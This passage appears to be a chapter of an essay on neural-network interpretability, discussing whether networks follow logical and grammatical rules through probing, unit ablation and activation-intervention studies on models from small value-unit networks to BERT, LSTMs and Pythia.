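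Some of the match was predictable, however, because the training required the network to *name* modus ponens as well as judge validity, so it had to separate those arguments from the rest somehow. Berkeley himself observes in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that anyone could predict that a network would have to detect the connective to do this task. Validity can also be determined without the traditional rules, by checking whether any of the four combinations of truth and falsity for the two letters makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This method uses no rule for modus ponens and gives the right answer for all 576 arguments. It is a counterexample to Berkeley's suggestion that the traditional rules may be the only way to determine validity, which would make it unsurprising that a successful network had found them.

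The missing condition matters more than Berkeley allows. The argument "If A then B; A; therefore not B" is clearly invalid, yet it meets every condition in the network's rule. The training set contained no argument like it. Whenever a conclusion contradicted the "then" part, the second premise contradicted the "if" part, so the network only had to check the second premise. The 14 input units can represent 48 arguments of this invalid form, and if the analysis is right, the network might well call them valid. Berkeley doesn't report testing this. Such a test would have been easy to run, and it could have shown whether the network's behaviour conformed to modus ponens or to a weaker rule that agrees with it on 576 examples.

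*Natural Deduction in Connectionist Systems* describes a later network that Bechtel did test on new cases. He trained it to construct short proofs one line at a time, using modus ponens and four other rules. On proofs with unfamiliar assignments of letters, it got 767 of 936 steps right, or 82%. In one group of 24 similar proofs, its errors on the first step depended on the order of the premises. That step should have produced the letter D, but the network failed at it in 14 of the 16 proofs with two of the premise orders and in none of the eight with the third. The order of the premises makes no difference to a rule of inference, so whatever the network had learned for that step was narrower than the rule, even though it had mastered every proof in its training set.

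### The rule and its description

Even if the bands had matched the textbook rule exactly, the rule might have been only in the analysts' description of the network. "Band B of unit 8" is the analysts' name for a range of activations. The output units receive only ten numbers, multiply each by a weight and add up the results.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen similarly see some justification for calling the interpretable parts of the network rules, but they deny that the network is itself a set of rules. Each hidden unit responds to several aspects of an argument, and several units respond to each aspect. Some bands have no interpretation, and these may contribute to the network's success in ways that a short rule leaves out. They also suspect that the bell-shaped activation function is partly responsible for the neat bands. Dawson and Medler (1996) confirm in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning* that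 the 1995 study did not find banding to be typical of networks with the standard function.

Dawson, who co-wrote the original analysis, came to think that Berkeley had gone too far in using it to argue that networks are really symbolic systems. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, call that conclusion "premature", because a network can have bands with clear meanings and still not combine them as a symbolic system would. Their example is a network that answers questions about family trees, such as "Who is Victoria's father?" Its bands mostly stand for groups of relatives, and the network identifies one person by combining several overlapping groups.

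If the objection is that modus ponens is not written down inside the network, it sets too high a standard, because, as Carroll's dialogue illustrates, even a system with written rules needs something unwritten to apply them. Davies would require only a causal common factor behind the network's verdicts on modus ponens arguments. The band analysis records only which activations accompany which arguments, so testing for a causal factor required intervening on the network.

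### Taking units out

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) did this in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, using another value unit network with nine hidden units, trained on the same problems. They forced one unit at a time to zero, presented the arguments again and counted the errors. Counting both valid and invalid arguments, the task contains 96 of modus ponens, 96 of modus tollens and 192 of each type of syllogism.

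| Unit removed | Modus ponens errors | Modus tollens errors | Alternative syllogism errors | Disjunctive syllogism errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 72 | 96 | 0 |
| 2 | 48 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 3 | 9 | 58 | 66 | 59 |
| 4 | 48 | 21 | 67 | 0 |
| 5 | 96 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Unit 6's activations had suggested that it detected "not both", and when the unit was removed, the network failed every "not both" argument and no others. Unit 8's activations had no interpretable structure, and removing it did no harm. These results support the interpretations drawn from the plots.

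Removing a single unit never damaged the network's performance on modus ponens alone. Without unit 5, the network failed on all the modus ponens arguments, but also on all the modus tollens arguments, which suggests that the two types share a mechanism for "if ... then". The network might still have a mechanism for modus ponens spread over several units, which removing units one at a time wouldn't isolate.

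Unit 5 also shows why the two kinds of evidence can lead to different conclusions. Its activations distinguished both "if ... then" and "not both", yet removing it caused no errors on "not both" arguments. The network may have had other ways to handle those arguments. The method may also be partly responsible, because setting a unit to zero changes little when its activation is already close to zero. In Berkeley's network, setting unit 8 to zero would lower its activation by 0.82 for "not both" and by only 0.03 for "or", although the unit clearly distinguishes the two.

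### Following a proof through a transformer

Removing a unit can show that a network needs it, but not what information the unit was passing on. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *A Implies B*, used a more informative intervention on three language models (Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2). They gave the models small problems such as this: A or B implies C; D implies E; A is true, B is false and D is true; what is the truth value of C? The models had to reply with a short proof, which should begin with the fact about A for this question, or with the fact about D if the question is about E instead.

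The researchers ran a model on both versions and copied activations from one run into the other. If a component carries the information about which conditional matters, copying its activation should push the model towards the other proof, whereas disabling it might produce nonsense. They traced the choice to a small set of attention heads with four jobs. Some heads find the conditional that the question calls for, some move information about it to the place where the answer begins, some process the facts, and some select the fact to state. The three models had similar but not identical mechanisms.

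Unlike the band analysis, this shows that the steps take part in producing the answer. The steps also occur in ordinary transformers, which were not built from value units or trained only to classify arguments. This doesn't show that the models would handle every case of modus ponens in the same way, because the problems were all similar in form and swapping the question mainly tests how a model selects its premises.

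The heads find "D implies E", which is a rule in the everyday sense but a premise in the proof, like the ones in Achilles's notebook. The model gets it from the prompt. Modus ponens is the rule that would let the model use that premise and the fact about D to reach the conclusion about E. If the model has modus ponens at all, it is in how the heads work together, and no head needs to find it written anywhere.

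## Sentence trees decoded from BERT

Berkeley and his colleagues could search recorded activations for patterns because their network was small. Researchers looking for grammatical structure in a large language model usually train a probe to find it. When the probe recovers the structure of a sentence, the network may have computed that structure, or the probe may have learned to compute it from the words.

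In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for whole sentence trees in BERT, using a probe they designed to be too simple to compute the structure itself.

### Distance in a tree and distance between activations

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "Dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb, so "chase" is linked to each. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Here it is 1 between the verb and either noun, and 2 between the nouns. The distances are enough to redraw the tree, because two words are linked exactly when the distance between them is 1.

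Adjacent words in a sentence can be far apart in its tree. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes just before "was" but is four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away. The chef is the one who has no food, so a network predicting how the story continues would benefit from registering the tree.

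The structural probe is a grid of numbers, B, that converts each activation h into a new list of numbers, Bh. Its estimate of the tree distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

To compute this, one subtracts one activation from the other, applies B, and sums the squares of the resulting numbers. Hewitt and Manning trained B on newspaper sentences with known trees to make d as close as possible to the true tree distance for every pair of words. The same B had to work for every sentence, and BERT's own training had included no trees.

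Suppose activations had only three numbers, with (1, 0, 4) for "dogs", (0, 0, −2) for "chase" and (0, 1, 4) for "cats". The squared distance is 2 between the two nouns and 37 between each noun and the verb, perhaps because the third number distinguishes nouns from verbs. Now let B keep only the first two numbers. The words move to (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the squared distance is 1 between the verb and each noun and 2 between the nouns, as in the tree. A real B computes weighted sums of all the numbers instead of dropping some.

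Squaring the distances matters because, if three nouns all depend on one verb, no arrangement of points puts each noun at an ordinary distance of 1 from the verb and 2 from the other nouns. Squared distances of 1 and 2 are possible if each link between the verb and a noun is at right angles to the others.

Hewitt and Manning built a tree from the estimates by linking the closest pair of words, then the next closest, skipping any link that would complete a loop, until all the words were connected. They counted how many of the correct links this method recovered in new sentences. They also tested ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and several baselines.

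| Source of the tree | Correct links recovered |
|---|---|
| BERT (large version), layer 15 | 82.5% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| ELMo's word vectors, passed through an LSTM layer with random weights | 59.8% |
| Weighted averages of ELMo's word vectors, favouring nearby words | 51.7% |
| Linking each word to the next, without a network | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors alone | 26.8% |

Linking neighbours works about half the time because many words depend on the word beside them, as in "Dogs chase cats". Comparing ELMo with the random LSTM layer is more informative. Both start from the same word vectors, produce activations of the same size and are tested with the same kind of probe, so the probe alone can't explain the 17-point gap. ELMo's training must have made the trees easier to recover. But the random layer's 59.8% shows that a probe can find many links even when the network hasn't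 learned how to combine words.

### Thermometers and craftspeople

Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To measure a probe's own ability to learn, they gave probes a task with no linguistic pattern to find.

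One of the real tasks was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word received one of the 45 labels at random and kept it wherever it occurred, so "cat" might always be labeled an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing the label of each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was hardly any better at predicting the grammatical labels but much better at memorizing the random ones. The probe on List's layer of 125 units could fit any labelling of the strings, so it would have no selectivity.

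Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to pick out the word that each word depends on. In the control version, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word a rule that it followed in every sentence, which was to attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones. A simpler probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%. A high score therefore shows little about a network if the probe could have learned arbitrary links equally well. Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe, which is less flexible than a probe with a hidden layer.

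Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats selectivity as a standard check, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a version of it to probes on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But a control score depends on the network as well as the probe, because the activation at "cat" encodes which word it is, and the word determines the random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the usual interpretation of control scores for this reason. Its own method scored about 74% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make that method the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper had ranked it the most selective.

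### How hard the probe has to work

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort needed to reach a probe's accuracy as well as the accuracy itself. Suppose Alice has the correct labels for a set of words, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch without using the activations. They each train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and continue until Bob has the full set.

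If the probe gives the correct label probability p, encoding that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit when p is 1/2, and about 5.5 bits when the probe gives 45 labels equal probability. When activations make the labels easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few examples, so the total number of bits is small.

The method can distinguish cases where accuracy is misleading. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encoded the random labels better. But the real labels took about 173,000 bits to send and the random ones 302,000. Voita and Titov also trained probes to identify the kind of link between two words, such as subject or object. Accuracy was 94.0% with a trained ELMo layer and 90.3% with a random one, but the labels took 43% more bits to send with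 the random layer.

These results held up when they varied the size of the probe, though all the probes were small networks of a similar kind. The number of bits still depends on the sort of probe that Alice and Bob agree to use. It measures how easily that sort of probe can learn the labels from the activations, which is useful, though less than one might have hoped to learn about the network.

### The information was already in the sentence

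Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make a more basic objection. They assume that probing aims to measure mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let S be a sentence and T some grammatical property of it. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, and processing a signal can't add information about T, so the activations contain at most as much information about T as the sentence does. Two different sentences will almost certainly never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could work back from the activations to the sentence, and no information has been lost either. Therefore

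I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S)).

Pimentel and colleagues apply this argument to properties of single words, but it works equally well for whole trees, and it is a serious problem for anyone who relies on decodability alone. A printed sentence contains all the information about its tree, since a linguist can draw the tree from it, but nobody thinks the page knows grammar. A network with random weights would usually preserve the information too. On this view, we would learn only about English from a perfect probe, not about BERT.

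There is no reason to restrict a probe when the aim is to measure information, so one study used powerful probes on a version of BERT trained on many languages. In English, the uncertainty about the kind of link between two words was 4.48 bits on average. A probe given only ordinary word vectors reduced it to 1.00 bit, and one given BERT's activations reduced it to 0.45 bits. BERT's advantage of 0.55 bits was about 12% of the original uncertainty, the largest in any of the eleven languages tested.

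The usual reply is that BERT could make grammatical information easier to extract without adding any. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. In several languages, they estimated that BERT contains less information about parts of speech than word vectors do, which their argument rules out. They attribute this to probes trained on limited data. The amount of information a probe could extract therefore differed from the amount present, even in experiments designed to measure only the latter.

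Ease of extraction also matters because a network's later layers can do only limited computation on the activations they receive. Each layer starts by computing weighted sums of them, as B does. If a weighted sum can recover the tree, the next layer could use the tree with little computation, but it probably couldn't if only a large probe can find it. Even when the next layer could use the tree, the network may not do so, which researchers can test by removing the decoded information.

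So the objection from information shows that we can't infer from a decodable tree that BERT has information about grammar that the sentence lacks. But when a simple probe does much better on a trained network than on a random one, we can still infer that training has rearranged the information in the sentence so that the tree is easy to decode.

### Trees for nonsense

A probe might also find the right links without relying on grammar. In "The dog ate the bone", it could link "ate" to "bone" because dogs eat bones. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, checked for this using sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They trained probes on ordinary English, then replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences with invented words that had suitable endings, which left the correct trees unchanged.

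The probes did worse on the nonsense sentences with all three models tested (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). One probe, trained to recover the links rather than the distances, found 15.4 percentage points fewer links on average, though with BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points.

For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured how closely its estimated distances correlated with the true ones. Their baseline gave all sentences of the same length the same typical tree. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

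They do not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. Training on ordinary sentences does not teach a probe to ignore meaning, and the probe might have relied more on grammar if its training had included nonsense. Some of the drop may also reflect ambiguity rather than failure. In "He hit the man with the stick", "with the stick" can go with "hit" or with "man", and only the meaning of the words helps a reader choose. If the words were invented, even a reader who knew the grammar perfectly would have to guess. It is unclear how much of the drop this explains.

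Hall Maudslay and Cotterell ask, "what empirical scores constitute knowing syntax?" They doubt that even a near-perfect score on this task would be enough, because the task ignores the direction and kind of each link. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without directions and kinds, but more than a billion with them. A probe can score fairly well on the simplified trees by learning which shapes are common.

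### Probes on newer models

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which are about 20 times the size of the larger BERT. The probes recovered links far better than the baselines, but they were biased towards words close together. When a subject and its verb were three words apart, accuracy on the link between them fell by about 40 percentage points.

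The probes even had trouble with "The keys to the cabinet are big", where they tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Language models usually choose the right verb form in sentences like this, and so did even the much older LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained. Either the models' choice doesn't depend on the distances that the probe measures, or the probe measures them badly, and a probe score can't show which.

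Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that the predictability of the words made little difference. This is consistent with the results on nonsense sentences, because an unexpected word, unlike an invented one, still has a meaning that the probe can use.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured how well probes recovered each of 42 grammatical relations in five models. The probes easily recovered the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in "was eaten", but did badly on the link between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The distance between the two words explained part of the variation, but the probes also did worse on relations where many dissimilar words could fill the governing position, as "burned" does here.

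Vigneaux and colleagues see this as a sign of limited abstraction, because an abstract rule should apply equally well to all the words it covers. If they are right, the models may be closer to having many narrow mechanisms than one causal common factor for each relation. But their evidence comes from probes, and a single B for all 42 relations may fit the more varied ones badly. They acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that the models use the structure the probes detect.

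In one recent experiment, the result is hard to blame on the probe's training. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested 13 models, with between 1 and 27 billion weights, on sets of questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three questions, the person eating has a direct link to the verb for eating, so the tree distance is 1. But compared with the first question, the probe estimated a longer distance in the second and a shorter one in the third. This happened in most layers of all 13 models. The trees used for training treat the three questions alike, so the difference can't have come from them and must reflect something in the activations.

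Chen and Chin connect the pattern with a later theory of Chomsky's, in which the mind builds a sentence in stages and closes off each stage once it is complete. They also replaced the activation of the main verb, such as "expect", with that of another verb, such as "think", without changing the other words. The theory predicts that this will move two of the probe's distances in opposite directions, which happened in 8 of the 13 models. The intervention shows that the main verb's activation affects the distances further on, but Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' choice of words depends on those distances.

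A comparison of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Chen and Chin, gives some reason to doubt a close connection. The accuracy of structural probes did not predict how well the models told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

### One tree, several grammars

Even if a probe recovered every tree perfectly and interventions showed the network using them, we still wouldn't know which grammatical rules the network follows. One grammar might have one rule that joins a verb to its object and a second that joins a subject to a verb, with or without an object. The second rule then applies to both "Dogs sleep" and "Dogs chase cats". Another grammar might have one rule for verbs without objects and a separate rule that attaches a subject and an object to a verb in a single step. For every sentence of either type, both grammars produce the same dependency tree.

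This is Quine's challenge again, applied to trees instead of sentences. Better decoding would not show which grammar the network matches, because both grammars give the same trees. As with Syst and List, an intervention might. Disabling the mechanism that attaches subjects should disrupt the parsing of both sentences in a network that matches the first grammar, but could disrupt only one in a network that matches the second.

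The trees were not meant to identify a grammar. Chen and Chin describe the standard behind the training trees as a broadly applicable way of annotating sentences and "explicitly not a generative grammar". Hewitt and Manning count it as an advantage that their probe can be used without settling some questions that divide linguists, such as whether a preposition depends on its noun or the noun on the preposition.

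The tree doesn't contain even the simple rule that verbs agree with their subjects. "The keys to the cabinet is rusty" breaks the rule but has the same links as the correct sentence. Hewitt reports in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that when he gave BERT a sentence with a singular subject and a plural verb, the probe still placed the two words close together. So decoding the trees doesn't show which agreement rule a network follows, and neither does decoding grammatical number. The tree makes it easy to find the subject, but the rule, if the network has one, is in how the network then uses the subject's number.

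## Grammatical number and whether decoded information is used

To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a network has to use the number of "keys" and ignore the number of "cabinet". Probes can usually recover both numbers, but this doesn't show that either one affects the choice of verb. Agreement is a good test of whether a network uses the information it encodes, because the rule predicts how the verb should change if someone alters the encoded number of "keys".

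### Information the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode a property only when their task requires it. The task was to classify whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers trained some networks on about 102,000 pairs whose main subjects were all singular, so the subject's number could not help with the answer, and others on the same amount of ordinary data. They then used a probe to try to decode the subject's number from each network's activations, where guessing would score 50%.

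With one type of LSTM, the probe scored 78.9% on the network trained only on singular subjects and 81.5% on the other. With three other designs, the two scores were less than a point apart. Part of the reason is that the networks started from ready-made word vectors, which carry a good deal of grammatical information. With random vectors, the scores fell to between 67% and 71% but were still almost the same for the two kinds of training.

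This control was imperfect because the automatic method for finding singular subjects matched the original labels only 88% of the time, so some plural subjects probably remained, and other nouns in the sentences still varied in number. An experiment with artificial strings avoids both problems. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

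A network can also encode what it needs and still give the wrong answer. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a network that had to fill in missing word endings in Basque. Even when it gave the wrong ending, its activations largely encoded the information needed for the right one.

### Correcting the number of the subject

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes both to read a network's activations and to change them. They studied an LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia. They first compared sentences where the model favoured the correct verb form with sentences where it favoured the wrong one. When the model favoured the wrong form, probes for grammatical number were already less accurate at the subject, well before the verb. After an intervening noun with the opposite number, their accuracy fell below chance.

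The researchers therefore paused the network just after the subject and used a probe to predict whether the coming verb should be singular or plural. They compared this prediction with the correct answer, shifted the activations slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error, and ran the network on the rest of the sentence. In "An official estimate issued in 2003", this turned a slight preference for "suggest" into a clear preference for "suggests" and hardly affected the network's predictions for the words in between.

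Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with random words of the same grammatical kind. The first gain is three sentences out of only 41, and the second is 18 out of 369. If the network did not use the pattern that the probe detected, the shift should not have helped. But many verbs stayed wrong, so the probe may have found only part of what the network uses.

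### Two units for number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied the same LSTM by setting each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and testing its choice of verb. Zeroing either of two units affected that choice much more than zeroing any of the others.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
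|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet ... | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boy greets ... | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boys near the car greet ... | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets ... | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. Each registers the subject's number, holds it while the network reads the intervening noun, and passes it on when the verb is due. Unit 1150 is active from the subject to its verb, even when another verb comes between them. Its unusually strong connections to the number units make them keep the stored number, so the network can treat the subject differently from other nouns.

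Performance on the easy sentences held up because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten units that update with every new noun, so after "The boys near the car" they encode "singular". Disabling these ten together impaired performance on the easy sentences. The network therefore has one mechanism that fits the agreement rule and another that fits the simpler rule of matching the verb to the most recent noun. When the network chose the wrong verb, units 776 and 988 almost always still encoded the correct number, and the researchers suspect that the other units interfered.

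### Removing a property everywhere

Disabling a unit removes everything the unit does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead tried to remove one property from a whole layer. They trained a linear probe to detect the property and then subtracted from each activation the part that the probe responds to:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w.

The earlier toy probe for plural nouns had weights w = (1.5, −0.5), with activations of (2, 1) for "keys" and (−0.4, 1) for "key". The subtraction changes these activations to (0.5, 1.5) and (0.26, 0.78). The weighted sum w·h′ is now 0 for both words, so the probe can't distinguish them. But the two activations still differ, and a new probe might separate them. The method therefore repeats the subtraction with new probes until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common answer. In the toy example, a second round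 would leave (0, 0) for both words, which would also erase all other information about them.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The intact model predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after removing the property |
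|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |

Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that the network uses that information. The result for grammatical links means little, because the method had to delete all but 30 of the activation's 768 directions.

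Phrase boundaries show the gap between encoding and use most clearly. A probe could identify phrase starts with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. But BERT's input in this experiment included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removal had a larger effect in the middle layers than elsewhere. BERT may use phrase boundaries early on and retain the information afterwards without using it.

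### Moving a verb into another clause

The properties Elazar and colleagues removed did not include grammatical number. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, adapted the method to study agreement and changed a property instead of removing it.

In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" comes after the relative clause "the officers love" and agrees with "skater". If the verb were inside the clause, it would have to agree with "officers". The researchers hid the verb from BERT and trained probes to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They then reversed the hidden verb's activation along the directions the probes had found, so that it encoded a position inside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, it should now favour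 "are".

Every layer encoded the boundaries of relative clauses, but the verb choices changed as the grammar predicts only when the researchers intervened on the middle layers. In the 12-layer version of BERT, directions found with one kind of relative clause also affected verbs in sentences with other kinds, which suggests that BERT has a fairly general category of relative clause.

I find this more convincing than a removal experiment because it predicts a particular mistake. General damage would make the choice between "is" and "are" less reliable, but there is no obvious reason it would favour the number of the noun inside the clause.

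### How interventions mislead

An intervention may remove more than its target. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical links, so the removal must have destroyed other information as well. Removing information about the subject's number may likewise remove information about the number of other nouns in the sentence, because the two often match.

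Another danger is pushing activations outside their normal range, because a network's response to activations that never occur in ordinary text may reveal little about how it normally works. Ravfogel and colleagues made the reversed part of the activation four times its original size, so a value of −1 became 4, though they saw similar trends with other sizes. Copying activations from a matching sentence, as Yao and colleagues did, reduces this risk because each copied value has occurred in a real sentence. Another precaution is to keep the change small. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a way to steer verb number, in models with up to 32 billion weights, by making the change at each word just strong enough to reverse the model's preference.

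An intervention can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use for the task. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reports an example in Pythia-70m, a small language model. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Switching on one feature at the end of phrases like "The dog that the woman sees" made the model strongly and consistently favour plural verbs. Without the intervention, the feature followed the number of "woman" rather than "dog", so its effect on the verb doesn't show that it normally carries the number of "dog" to the main verb.

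Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that researchers should also check whether a feature normally takes different values in the relevant singular and plural sentences. This check is a form of decoding. Although a probe alone can't show that a network uses a property, an intervention needs something like a probe to show that the network normally uses it.

### Harding's three conditions

In 2023 Harding proposed an account of representation that requires both kinds of evidence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the account's three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding included the last condition because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain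 its failures.

Units 776 and 988 clearly satisfy the conditions of information and use. The best evidence of misrepresentation comes from the sentences for which Giulianelli and colleagues corrected the network's activations. In these sentences, the number information was apparently already wrong when the network processed the subject, and the network favoured the wrong verb. Correcting the activations sometimes made it favour the right one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar case in a small network that compares pairs of inputs. Part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, which helps explain its wrong answer.

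Calling a state mistaken requires a view about what it is supposed to represent. After "The boys near the car", the ten short-range units carry "singular". This is a mistake if they represent the subject's number, but not if they represent the latest noun's number, and their behaviour fits the second reading better. On that reading, the network could choose the wrong verb without misrepresenting anything, because the wrong units controlled the choice. *Representation in large language models* rejects the condition, partly because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves.

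People make similar mistakes, such as "The key to the cabinets are". *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) finds that language models reliably predict this effect when the intervening noun is in a prepositional phrase. We don't usually conclude from such a slip that the speaker doesn't know the rule. Chomsky would call it a failure of performance. So an occasional error of this kind is weak evidence that a network lacks the rule.

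Still, Harding's conditions concern properties rather than rules. A network that always matched the verb to the most recent noun could satisfy all three conditions for grammatical number.

### One agreement rule or several

Yao and colleagues have the strongest evidence for a single mechanism, because their circuit in Pythia-1b works for several types of sentence. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 67% of the preference for the correct verb when nothing came between subject and verb, and more in the other types. Within the circuit's attention head, the number information passes through a single direction. Intervening on this direction had about as much effect as intervening on the whole head, while intervening on the rest of the head's output had almost none. This is close to what Davies meant by a causal common factor.

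The mechanism became more compact during training. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1b already got 99% of the test pairs right, but it relied mainly on two other attention heads. It later shifted to the head it uses now and to fewer neurons, while its accuracy stayed high. Tests of its verb choices alone would not have revealed this change.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found a less unified mechanism in the smaller Pythia-70m. When a verb comes straight after its subject, the model doesn't need to move number information between word positions. When other words intervene, the information reaches the verb both directly and through the word after the subject. These longer routes can interfere when a verb does come straight after its subject. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular to agree with "minister", but the longer route brings in the plural number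 of "lawyers". Removing the responsible feature eliminated much of the interference.

All these routes start from a shared way of marking plural nouns, and they all work largely by suppressing a feature that favours singular verbs by default. The model arguably has one way of relating a noun's number to a verb's form and several ways of finding the right noun. Finding the right noun matters because the agreement rule is specifically about subjects. By Davies's standard, Pythia-70m has a common factor for the general connection between plural nouns and plural verbs, but it is less clear that it has one for agreement with the subject.

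In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared many kinds of grammatical rule in seven models with up to 7.2 billion weights. For each of 67 tests, they selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Pairs of tests for subject-verb agreement shared 40% of these units on average. Tests for different types of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement and the agreement in "these keys", shared 15% to 23%. Agreement tests shared only 6% to 8% with tests for other kinds of grammar.

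The researchers conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models. However, the agreement units overlapped by 13% with units that responded when the researchers replaced a noun or verb without breaking a grammatical rule, so some of the sharing may have little to do with agreement. Disabling the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but in one model disabling the selected units lowered it by only 0.8. The method may also favour units that react to an error over units that help choose the verb.

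The two grammars of "-s" give the same answer for every sentence, but one may describe some networks better than the other does. Pythia-70m mostly marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default, which better fits the grammar that adds "-s" unless the subject is plural or one of a few pronouns. In Pythia-1b, too, the neurons that detect plural subjects respond to singular subjects about as they do to words that aren't nouns. The older LSTM has a separate unit for each number and doesn't clearly fit either grammar better.

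## Othello boards and planetary orbits

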